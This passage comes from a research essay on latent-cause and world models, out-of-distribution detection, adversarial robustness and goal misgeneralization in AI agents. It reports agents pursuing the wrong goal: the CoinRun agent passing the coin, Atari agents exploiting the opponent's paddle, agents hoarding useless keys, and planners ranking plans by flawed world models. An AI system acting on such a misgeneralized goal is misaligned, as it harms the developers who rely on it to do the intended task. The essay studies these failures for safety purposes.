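These encoders started from networks already trained on very large collections of images. Networks pretrained on the smaller ImageNet collection still did poorly on unseen backgrounds. Accuracy generally improved with more pretraining data, as with DINOv2, and was strong with SigLIP 2, which was trained on pictures and their captions. Training with labels also helped.

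An encoder can therefore learn to separate animals from backgrounds without a decoder if it sees enough examples. It may have seen the supposedly new combinations in training, since a large collection of web pictures could include a penguin on sand. Brady and colleagues argue only that inversion generalizes about as well from less data. Their comparison can't show how much data an encoder needs, because the pretrained networks also differed in architecture and training method.

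*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* suggests that the variety of training data matters more than its quantity. Its experiments varied how many of the possible combinations a model saw in training. Models that saw enough of them learned to represent an input as a sum of components, one for each concept. The paper proves that a model with this structure can generalize perfectly from a few combinations. The structure is close to the additive rule that Brady and colleagues build into a decoder, but here the encoder learns it from the data. The pretrained networks DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but still made errors, which suggests they had learned the structure only in part.

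A developer who can collect varied pictures may find that easier than building and inverting a decoder. Varied data also helped the coin agent, which became much better at finding the coin after training on a few levels that had it in a different place. Inversion is more attractive when nobody can collect examples of the new combinations, although replay still requires the developer to know which causes to recombine.

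The theory assumes that each picture corresponds to exactly one set of latent values, which fails when one object completely hides another. Complex shadows and reflections may not fit the formula either. A penguin's reflection in wet sand, for example, depends on the animal, the ground and the light together. The experiments used clean scenes with at most two animals, because the researchers needed to know every cause of each picture.

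### Render-and-compare on photographs

Other researchers have tried inverse graphics on real photographs, where they have less control over what is new to the system. Their systems use *render-and-compare*, a search that adjusts an object's three-dimensional pose until a rendering of the object matches the photograph. In *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare*, Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built RCNet, which uses this method to identify both the object and its pose.

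RCNet represents each category, such as cars or chairs, as a box-shaped mesh with a learned list of numbers, or features, at each point. A neural network first converts the photograph into a grid of similar features. RCNet then projects each category's mesh onto the grid and adjusts the pose to minimize an error:

error = ½ Σ ‖fᵢ − Cᵢ‖² (over the object) + ½ Σ ‖fᵢ − b‖² (over the background)

Here fᵢ is the photograph's feature at position i, Cᵢ is the feature of the mesh point that covers it, and b is a single feature that stands for any background. RCNet chooses the category with the lowest error. It reconstructs features, not pixels, and its model of the background is very simple. Because all categories share the same b, a beach can add little evidence for a seal, although the network that computes the features may still let in some information about the surroundings.

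The researchers tested it on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs in which one aspect of the object or scene differs from the training data. They compared it with a ResNet-50 and with the system from *NeMo* (2021), an earlier render-and-compare method for estimating pose. These are the shares of objects each system classified correctly:

| What differs from training | ResNet-50 | NeMo | RCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
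| Surroundings | 54.7% | 52.2% | 85.2% |
| Pose | 63.0% | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| Shape | 59.3% | 54.8% | 84.6% |
| Texture | 59.5% | 45.5% | 90.3% |
| Weather | 51.3% | 40.4% | 82.4% |
| Average | 57.2% | 46.3% | 86.0% |

RCNet was nearly 29 points better than the ResNet on average, but NeMo, which also searches for the best reconstruction, was 11 points worse. NeMo uses a separate feature network for each category, so nothing in its training makes the features of cars differ from those of chairs. RCNet shares one network among all categories and has a discriminative objective that trains their features to be distinct. Render-and-compare alone therefore can't explain RCNet's success, and the evidence favors combining it with discriminative training. Similarly, Chang Ortega and colleagues' partly generative networks matched people's judgments best.

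RCNet's advantage in classification also did not extend to pose. It estimated the pose to within 30 degrees for 51.9% of the objects, compared with 51.8% for the ResNet. This is surprising because RCNet classifies by fitting a pose, and it means RCNet often found the right category but the wrong pose. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a system has inferred the rest of the scene correctly.

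The ResNet may also have been a weak baseline. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection, took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it only for classification. It averaged 69.8% over the same five kinds of change. The test pictures differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between RCNet and a well-trained ordinary classifier is probably smaller than 29 points. The two papers share several authors, including Alan Yuille, who with Kersten argued for analysis by synthesis in 2006.

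Zhao and colleagues found that changes to a picture lowered accuracy more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. Their ResNet-50 classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly. Unfamiliar surroundings lowered this by 18.8 points and an unfamiliar pose by 7.8 points. With both, accuracy fell by 40.4 points, to 43.5%. Tests that change one thing at a time may therefore overestimate how well a system will perform in use.

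They also compared NeMo with a ResNet-based method on pose alone. NeMo was 8.2 points more accurate when the object had an unfamiliar shape and 11.7 points more accurate when it had an unfamiliar pose. With unfamiliar textures, surroundings or weather, its lead was at most 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. NeMo models an object's geometry explicitly, and its robustness was mostly limited to changes in geometry. It had even less of an advantage in Jesslen and colleagues' own tests, on the earlier version of the collection. For unfamiliar poses, NeMo's estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose for 35.3% of objects, and the ResNet's was for 34.5%.

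A more detailed model of shape can make pose estimates more precise. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) describes a system whose meshes can change shape to fit an object. On OOD-CV, its pose estimates were about as accurate as the best competing methods' when errors of up to 30 degrees were allowed, and more accurate than all of them when the limit was 10 degrees.

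Such systems need more information in training than a classifier does. RCNet learns from photographs for which people have recorded each object's three-dimensional pose. Zhao and colleagues estimate that annotating the roughly 8,000 pictures they collected themselves took about 15 minutes each, or 2,000 hours in total. Brady and colleagues' autoencoder learned its slots without labels, but only on far simpler scenes.

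Changing the training pictures helped in almost the opposite cases to modeling geometry. Zhao and colleagues used AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture. It raised the ResNet-based method's pose accuracy by about 4 to 6 points with unfamiliar textures, surroundings or weather, and by less than a point with unfamiliar shapes, but lowered it slightly with unfamiliar poses. AugMix also raised NeMo's accuracy in unfamiliar weather from 49.8% to 56.7%, so the two approaches can work together.

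## Whether a generative model can tell that an input is unfamiliar

A system that misjudges new situations would be less dangerous if it could recognize them as new. A discriminative classifier can be confident about a picture unlike any it has seen, whereas a generative model can estimate p(x), how likely such a picture is. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested using this estimate to validate a network's answers, so that a system could refuse to answer when p(x) is too low. An agent could use the same check to stop or ask for instructions before acting on its goal. The warning would have to come in time, because most of the CoinRun agent's requests for help came after it had already passed the coin.

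### House numbers that seem more familiar than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then compared the likelihoods it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs with those it gave to SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They also trained Glow on pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST and tested it on handwritten digits from MNIST.

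The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of color values in a picture. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
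| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

In both cases the model assigned a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so the difference in the first pair adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. A filter that rejected low-likelihood inputs would reject ordinary photographs before it rejected pictures of house numbers.

Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

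Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to simple pixel statistics. The two collections have similar average colors, but the pixel variance of the house-number images is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the color channel. Making pictures grayer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

### Why the likeliest point is not a typical one

A calculation with a normal distribution shows how this can happen even if a model is perfect. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a list of such numbers depends only on its distance r from the all-zero list:

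log p(x) = constant − r²/2

The density is highest when all 1,000 numbers are zero. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so for a random sample r² is close to 1,000 and r is close to 31.6. Nearly all samples have an r between 29 and 34, a region called the *typical set*. The density there is lower than at zero by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷, but samples still fall there because the space has vastly more volume at that distance than near zero.

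Data that varies too little lies closer to the center. If the variance were 0.8 instead of 1, r² would average 800 instead of 1,000, and the density would be about e¹⁰⁰ times that of a genuine sample. Similarly, images of house numbers vary less than photographs and lie closer to the center.

This explanation fits the fact that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything resembling a house number, even though it gives house numbers a high likelihood. However, some researchers dispute it and blame errors in the models' estimates instead, as *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) notes in its review of the problem.

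### Repairing the likelihood

If familiar inputs have a typical likelihood, a detector should reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built such a detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if that average is too far from the average for the training data.

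With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of batches of ordinary photographs. However, an agent facing a single strange scene has no batch to average over. The test also failed altogether on some collections, such as CIFAR-10 pictures shown to a Glow model trained on celebrity photographs. The model's likelihoods for these pictures were almost the same as for new celebrity photographs, so no threshold could separate them.

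A more basic objection is that p(x) doesn't answer the question. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the probability that an input came from a different source depends on a ratio:

p(x | other source) / p(x | training source)

The Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new house numbers, while the CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389. Over the 3,072 color values in an image, that is a difference of about 1,000 bits. Developers could therefore identify house numbers easily by comparing the two models, but only if they already suspected that house numbers would turn up.

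Bomatter and colleagues list the drawbacks of such *likelihood ratios*. Most versions need more computation and a second model trained on examples of something unfamiliar. Another version uses an image's compressed file size to correct for how simple the image is, so it needs a compression program suited to the type of data.

The paper's own method doesn't use the likelihood. It runs a generative model backward to turn a picture into a list of numbers, then checks whether they behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. A list of 1,000 zeros would fail, because identical values don't look like random draws. The method was better than the plain likelihood or a typicality test at telling apart CIFAR-10, house numbers and celebrity photographs.

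Those tests used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, and small choices in such tests can matter a lot. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An earlier detector scored 0.999 at separating CIFAR-10 from celebrity photographs when researchers enlarged the smaller pictures, because enlarging blurred them and the detector picked up the blur. It scored 0.502 when they shrank the larger pictures instead.

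### Reconstructing handwritten digits

A system can measure how closely it can reproduce an input instead of computing p(x). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits in MNIST. To classify a picture, their system searches each generator's latent variables for the best match and picks the digit whose generator comes closest. If even the closest match is poor, the system can decline to answer.

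One type of generator classified 97.81% of new digits correctly, and another, which used an encoder instead of the search, reached 98.35%. The researchers then mixed the digits with 31,460 characters from other alphabets, which made up 76% of the test. Any answer for one of these characters counted as wrong. An ordinary network was wrong on 6.1% of the pictures it was most confident about, so no confidence threshold could eliminate its errors. The generators' error fell to zero as they declined to classify more pictures. The researchers got the best results by using the generators to select which pictures to classify and the ordinary network to classify them.

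Unlike a character from another alphabet, an *adversarial attack* is designed to cause a mistake, by making a small change to an input. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested analysis by synthesis against such attacks. The system has one variational autoencoder per digit. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random settings of the latent variables, improves the best one in 50 steps, and uses the result to estimate the likelihood of the picture under that digit. It doesn't use the encoders at test time, because an encoder is itself a network that attacks can fool.

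They compared it with an ordinary network and with the defense from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trains a discriminative network on attacked pictures. They also tested a version of their system that first turns every pixel black or white. The table shows accuracy against the best of many attacks. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Change the attacker may make | Ordinary network | Trained on attacks | Analysis by synthesis | Same, black and white |
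|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Total change of up to 1.5 (root of the summed squares) | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Up to 0.3 for every pixel | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any change to up to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The network trained on attacks resisted the kind used in its training, which changes every pixel a little, but did poorly against other kinds. Analysis by synthesis did well against attacks it had never trained on, though no single version did best against every attack. When an attack on it succeeded, the altered digit often looked ambiguous to people too.

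### Why photographs are harder

Neither approach to digits carried over easily to the pictures in CIFAR-10. In a preliminary test, the system of Schott and colleagues classified only 54% of them correctly without any attack. The network trained on attacks classified 46% correctly while under attack.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) compared how models based on Glow handled digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The models computed the likelihood of a picture under each label and rejected pictures whose overall likelihood was too low. The best one classified 99.3% of the digits and 84.0% of the photographs correctly. One attack started from a real picture of the wrong class and moved it toward the target picture, while keeping the wrong label and a likelihood high enough to avoid rejection. It always came within the allowed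 distance of the target for photographs but never for digits.

To find out why, the researchers blended pairs of pictures from different classes. For digits, the likelihood dropped sharply halfway through the blend, and the model accepted every step for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. For photographs, it accepted every step for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than real photographs. The threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test photographs.

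When Fetaya and colleagues put the handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, the model still classified 98% correctly but again treated blends as real, so the subject of the pictures was not the cause. A label chosen from ten possibilities carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while the likelihood of a detailed picture involves thousands of bits. A model can therefore describe backgrounds very well and still represent the boundary between a 3 and an 8 poorly.

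They also proved that even a nearly perfect model has no general guarantee. In their example, an attacker can move about half of all correctly classified inputs a short distance into a region where the model is confidently wrong and the likelihood is higher than before. That region can be tiny because volume grows rapidly with radius in many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 21,000, so many inputs can lie just outside a very small region.

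Newer generative models trained on larger pictures still have difficulty recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using its error at removing noise to flag unfamiliar pictures. It did reasonably well at detecting photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, but failed badly on close-ups of textures such as stripes, which it often reconstructed accurately without having trained on them. Fourteen discriminative networks missed most unfamiliar pictures, accepting an average of 66.5% of them when the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

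Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why reconstruction error can mislead. For an ideal model of the training data, the average error on unfamiliar pictures has two parts:

error = error of an ideal model for those pictures + extra error from using the wrong model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary photographs are so complicated that even an ideal model of them leaves an error of 10. An ideal model of stripes might leave an error of only 4 on stripes, and using the photograph model instead might add 3. The stripes' total error of 7 is lower than the photographs' 10, so the stripes seem more familiar.

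DUO adds a second signal: how strongly the features in a middle layer of the network respond to tiny changes in the input. On 12 pairs of datasets, the combined score raised the average AUROC by about 6 points over the best earlier method, with especially large gains on high-resolution images. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so developers could use it as a practical warning for unfamiliar kinds of image, though not as a guarantee.

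### New kinds of image and new combinations

A cow on a beach is a different problem, because the cow and the beach are both familiar and only their combination is rare. In the invented example of cows and seals, 49% of the training pictures show a cow on grass and 1% show a cow on a beach. The rarer combination lowers a picture's likelihood by a factor of 49, which is 5.6 bits. Glow needed more than 10,000 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph, so ordinary differences between pictures would hide such a small change. A smooth beach could also give the whole picture a higher likelihood than one with detailed grass.

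A latent-cause model could avoid this problem by checking its latent variables instead of the pixels. If it infers "cow" and "beach" separately, it can detect that the two rarely occurred together. Li, Lu and colleagues similarly recommend measuring probability on a coarse description of the input that keeps only the relevant differences. Choosing that description takes judgment. If a collection has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that tracks each breed's frequency will typically rate a dog as 100 times less likely than a cat, which is useless to someone looking for other species.

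The check also depends on inferring the hidden causes correctly. A system that relied on encoders like those Brady and colleagues tested on images of penguins in deserts would probably infer a familiar combination instead and give no warning.

Refusing to act is also not always the right response, since people want a classifier to recognize the cow. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures. It got better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions fell by more than 10%. For an agent, a rare combination matters most when the agent's possible goals call for different actions, as in CoinRun when the coin is in the middle of a level. A measure of unfamiliarity alone can't detect whether the goals call for different actions.

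## Game agents that model objects and their motion

An agent's goal can refer to a coin only if the agent has a variable that represents the coin, and the CoinRun agent probably had none. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that divides the screen into objects and learns how each kind of object moves and which encounters bring reward. The agent infers these things with a generative model, so it is a latent-cause model that also acts.

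### From pixels to a plan

AXIOM has four parts. Each is a *mixture model*, which explains every observation as a member of one of several groups.

1. Pixels into objects. Each pixel has a color and a place on the screen. AXIOM explains it with one of up to 32 slots, and each slot holds an object's position, color, width and height.
2. Objects into types. AXIOM groups objects with similar color and shape, so what it learns about one bomb applies to all bombs.
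3. Motion into simple rules. Each rule is linear, x_t = D · x_{t−1} + b, where x is the object's state and D and b are fixed numbers. "Ball in free flight" might be one rule and "paddle moving left" another. An object follows one rule until something makes it switch.
4. Events into groups. An event combines an object's type, position and speed with the type and distance of the nearest object and the agent's action. Each group of events predicts the next motion rule and the reward.

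All four parts grow as the game goes on. AXIOM adds a new group when even the best existing one explains an observation y too poorly:

log p(y | best group) < log p₀(y) + log α

Here p₀ is the probability of y under an empty group, and α sets how readily the model grows. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge similar groups of events. For example, if the ball has hit the bottom of the screen in several places and led to a penalty each time, merging can combine these events into one rule for the whole bottom edge.

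To act, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions and scores each one:

score = Σ γ^t · (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain), with γ = 0.99

Information gain measures how much the model would learn about its groups of events from the simulated events. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

AXIOM has built-in assumptions that the world consists of objects, that these objects move by piecewise linear rules, and that they affect each other at close range. The paper describes this as a limitation, since a system for less orderly worlds would have to discover such assumptions itself.

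### Scores after 10,000 steps

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten simple games they designed, which use single-color shapes and rewards of +1 or −1. They compared it with BBF, which learns to act without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. The table shows the total reward over the first 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
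|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact (break bricks with a ball) | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Explode (catch falling bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce (a form of Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Jump (leap over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 |
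| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the best average in six games and tied for the best in two. It did worse than both rivals in Drive and Cross, although the paper describes it as better or on par in every game. Its largest leads came in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions. Without merging, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. These results show that AXIOM learns quickly in games that suit its assumptions, but they don't test whether it keeps the same goal when conditions change.

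A good score in Cross can be misleading. A version of the agent without information gain scored −7, the best result of any version, because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions. Information gain had led the agent into the cars because collisions were informative at first.

### When an object changes color or shape

Halfway through training, the researchers changed either the colors of everything on the screen or the shapes of the objects, turning squares into circles and triangles. AXIOM coped well with new shapes and kept assigning the objects to their old types. One likely reason is that it describes an object's shape only by its width and height, which differ little between a square and a circle of the same size.

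Changing the colors often lowered AXIOM's score for a while. In Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs that a bomber drops. After the change, AXIOM created new types for the bucket and the bombs and assigned the bomber to the bucket's old type. Its predictions of motion and reward depend on an object's type, so what it had learned about bombs landing in the bucket no longer applied to the recolored objects.

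A goal that depends on inferred types can therefore fail in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AXIOM describes color on a scale from 0 to 1, that coins average 0.2 and dogs 0.8, and that each type has a standard deviation of 0.05. A coin recolored to 0.5 is six standard deviations from both averages. AXIOM would probably give it a new type, with no reward attached, and might ignore it. A coin recolored to 0.75 is only one standard deviation from the dog average, so AXIOM would treat it as a dog and avoid it. In both cases the rule "touch coins" is unchanged, but the agent no longer applies it to the recolored coin.

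AXIOM recovered because it continued to learn from rewards after the change. The CoinRun agent got no further training after the coin moved, so its test was harder. AXIOM was also no more robust than DreamerV3 or BBF. DreamerV3 also coped with new shapes, and its performance sometimes dropped and then recovered after a color change. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, and the researchers suspect it had not yet learned enough for the change to matter.

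Telling AXIOM to ignore color when it inferred object types removed the effect of the color change in some games, including Explode. It didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape. The fix also depended on someone knowing that color had become unreliable.

Even correct types would not guarantee a goal about coins, because AXIOM's groups of events include the player's position as well as the nearest object's type. If it played CoinRun, every rewarded event in training would involve both a coin and the right end of the level. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1 and there are two equally common groups (the numbers are again invented):

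- rewarded events: average position 0.9, standard deviation 0.1, and a coin nearby in 99% of cases
- unrewarded events: average position 0.5, standard deviation 0.3, and a coin nearby in 1% of cases

For a player next to a coin at position 0.5, the likelihood is proportional to (1/0.1) × e⁻⁸ × 0.99 ≈ 0.0033 for the rewarded group and (1/0.3) × 0.01 ≈ 0.033 for the unrewarded group. The model would therefore predict only a 9% chance of reward. If the coin's position had varied more in training, so that the rewarded events had a standard deviation of 0.2, the predicted chance would be 95%.

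AXIOM might still touch the coin for information gain, since the combination is unusual, and a reward would then correct its model. This works only if AXIOM still receives a correct reward signal after training.

### Atari agents that watched the wrong paddle

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether agents that play Atari games well have learned the intended skills. They built HackAtari, a set of 224 variations on 33 games, by changing values in a game's memory while it runs. Most variations make the game easier. If an agent does worse on an easier game, added difficulty can't be the explanation.

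In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Earlier research found that agents used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced an agent's choices didn't reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The HackAtari variation freezes the opponent while the ball travels toward the agent. This doesn't affect a player who watches the ball, but the agents' performance dropped.

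Every agent tested also did worse on average across about 30 variations of 17 games. For comparison, the researchers recruited people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number). Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. People improved on 13 of 15 games, did slightly worse on one (Bank Heist) and clearly worse on another (Ms. Pac-Man, with a new maze). IMPALA, which still averaged above expert human level on the variations, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

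The comparison favors people somewhat, because they could keep learning during the variation and the agents could not. But that advantage can't easily explain why agents did so badly when the game got easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a highway, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of the raw screen. Color changes had very little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, did best. They lost about 20% overall, and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

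These agents got their objects from a separate extraction step, whereas AXIOM infers them with a generative model. This protected them from AXIOM's error of inferring the wrong object types after a change of color, but not from learning shortcuts. The earlier research on Pong found that agents given the ball's position directly also relied on the opponent's paddle. An agent can receive the right variable and still learn a policy based on another one that worked equally well in training.

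Some of these failures involve capabilities rather than goals. A Pong agent that misses the ball can no longer play well, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill but went to the wrong place. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who must reach her child, but agents tend to fight enemies instead. The reward itself may cause this, since the game awards points for punching enemies.

### Better predictions and a wrong reward

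AXIOM and DreamerV3 learn to predict rewards as well as movement, so the warning from Ngo and colleagues about biased reward models applies to them: better predictions of movement can make goal misgeneralization worse. PlaNet, a predecessor of DreamerV3 that they use as an example, has three learned models:

- a state model, which infers the current hidden state from past observations and actions
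- a transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts the next state from the last state and action
- a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts the reward in each state

PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads and adds up the predicted rewards.

Ngo and colleagues also describe an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open boxes, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. That agent did not plan with a world model, but suppose a similar one did. Its reward model gives one point for every key, and each useless key wastes time worth one point to the developers. The agent might collect three useless keys with a poor transition model and eight with an accurate one. The accurate model would then raise both the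 developers' loss and the agent's predicted reward from three points to eight.

This argument is based on how such agents work, not on an experiment, and it assumes that the reward model stays wrong. A better state model could help correct the reward model if the agent also saw levels that separated keys from boxes. If the argument holds, developers should test the reward model separately, because good predictions of motion are no evidence that the reward model is right.

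### When a world model ranks plans wrongly

Even with the correct reward, a small error in the transition model can lead to a bad plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem by comparing policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) for its value according to the world model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies with

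J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

A planner that relied on the model would then choose π′ over π, although π is better.

The paper proves that when the available policies include a continuous range, a world model must reverse the order of at least one pair, unless it ranks all the policies exactly by their real values or they all have equal value in reality or in the model. The proof considers slight adjustments to a policy in every possible direction. If some adjustment raises the policy's value in reality but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no policy has such an adjustment, the two rankings are identical. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

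Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a large one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state. A reversal counts only if the model and reality each favor their preferred policy by more than ε. No such reversal is possible if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

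H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the horizon H is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends H to only 101 steps. The result applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions. It also describes the worst case, so an actual planner may never encounter the reversed pair.

The paper also proves that for every such reversal, some wrong reward function would produce the same preference in an accurate model. An observer who sees only that an agent prefers π′ to π therefore can't tell whether its world model or its goal is wrong.

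### Good pictures with the rewards missing

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, looked for where world models go wrong. They had models predict 60 steps of an Atari game from a real starting point, using actions recorded in a real game. A separate program read the rewards from the predicted frames, and the researchers compared the predicted total with the real one. They then replaced a few predicted steps with real ones and measured how much the error fell.

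The main results cover 44 combinations of game and model that passed reliability checks. Replacing the steps around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for replacing equally many random steps and 15% for replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors. The models drew the steps around rewards and episode ends about as well as other steps, but often left out the one detail that showed a reward.

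Most of these events were missing, not just late. In Freeway, one model reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step, and counting those up to eight steps early or late raised this only to 15%. A different network, of the kind used in diffusion models, reproduced 94%. The same network did as well when trained with an ordinary squared-error objective, so the improvement came from the network rather than from diffusion-style training.

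The errors also affected decisions. Liu and Tang had models rank eight plans for each of 150 game states. Restoring the reward steps improved the ranking in all seven combinations they could measure reliably. The median normalized loss from choosing the wrong plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141.

This supports the worry that a model trained to reproduce the whole CoinRun screen might leave out the coin because it covers very few pixels. A planner using such a model could fail the first of the three conditions even if its predicted frames looked almost perfect, because the coin, which its goal is about, would be missing from them.

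### World models trained on expert behavior

A world model can also reflect the goal of whoever produced its training data. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of experts doing one task and tested them on other tasks in the same environment. For example, the expert in Push-T moves toward a block and pushes it to a target, while the test task Avoid-T requires the agent to keep away from the block. The physics is the same and each position and action is familiar, but many combinations of positions and actions were rare in training.

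In the expert's recordings, each state nearly always comes with the same kind of action. If the expert chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), a model can fit the data by learning

p(s′|s) = Σ p(s′|s, a) · π(a|s)

A model learned from an expert's play can predict what happens next when the expert is in control, whatever action the model receives. If the expert always moved right when the block was on its right, the model may predict a move to the right even when the planner tries moving left. In a test for this problem, changing the action while keeping the state fixed changed the prediction less in places where the expert's goal had strongly restricted its actions.

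Nam and colleagues tested five world models that learn from images, and all had trouble with the new tasks. The researchers also trained three simpler models that received the true positions of the agent and the objects. Planning with these models worked at least as well as on the original task when the new task needed only free movement. Planning consistently got worse when the task required contact with an object, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

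Having the right variables was therefore enough for free movement but not for contact. Brady and colleagues' theory of decoders suggests why, since new combinations are easiest to handle when each part contributes separately. During contact, an action's effect depends on the agent and the object together, so knowing how each behaves alone isn't enough to predict it.

Lower prediction error did not always mean better plans either. In a two-room environment, all types of model predicted movement more accurately on a new route than on the original task, but the models that learned from images planned worse on the new route.

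AnyGoal gives its planner the goal, so its results concern the transition model and can't show whether an agent would learn the right goal from rewards. The agents in the HackAtari study learned from rewards but did not plan with a world model. AXIOM does both, but its tests changed how objects looked, not where the reward was. No experiment in these papers trains a world-model agent on CoinRun, or on a similar game with two possible goals, and then tests it with the goals separated and no further training. Such a test could distinguish a wrong goal from a missing variable, because researchers could check whether the agent's model registered the moved coin and how much reward it predicted for touching it.

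## Language models that infer what kind of author wrote the training data

The world models in *AnyGoal* absorbed the goal of the expert whose play they learned from. Language models learn from text by a vast number of people, each with their own reasons for writing. Knowing who is writing a text helps to predict how it will continue. For example, a guest's complaint and a hotel's brochure may both mention the pool but continue differently.

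The kind of author is then a latent variable, here called a:

p(next words | text so far) = Σ p(next words | text so far, a) · p(a | text so far)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is reading a forum post about car repair. It assigns a 90% probability to the writer being an expert, who gives bad advice 1% of the time, and 10% to the writer being a prankster, who gives bad advice 80% of the time. The probability of bad advice is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089. If the writer gives bad advice about brakes, the probability that they are a prankster rises to 0.08 / 0.089, or about 90%, and the probability that their next piece of advice, about tires, is also bad rises from 8.9% to 72%.

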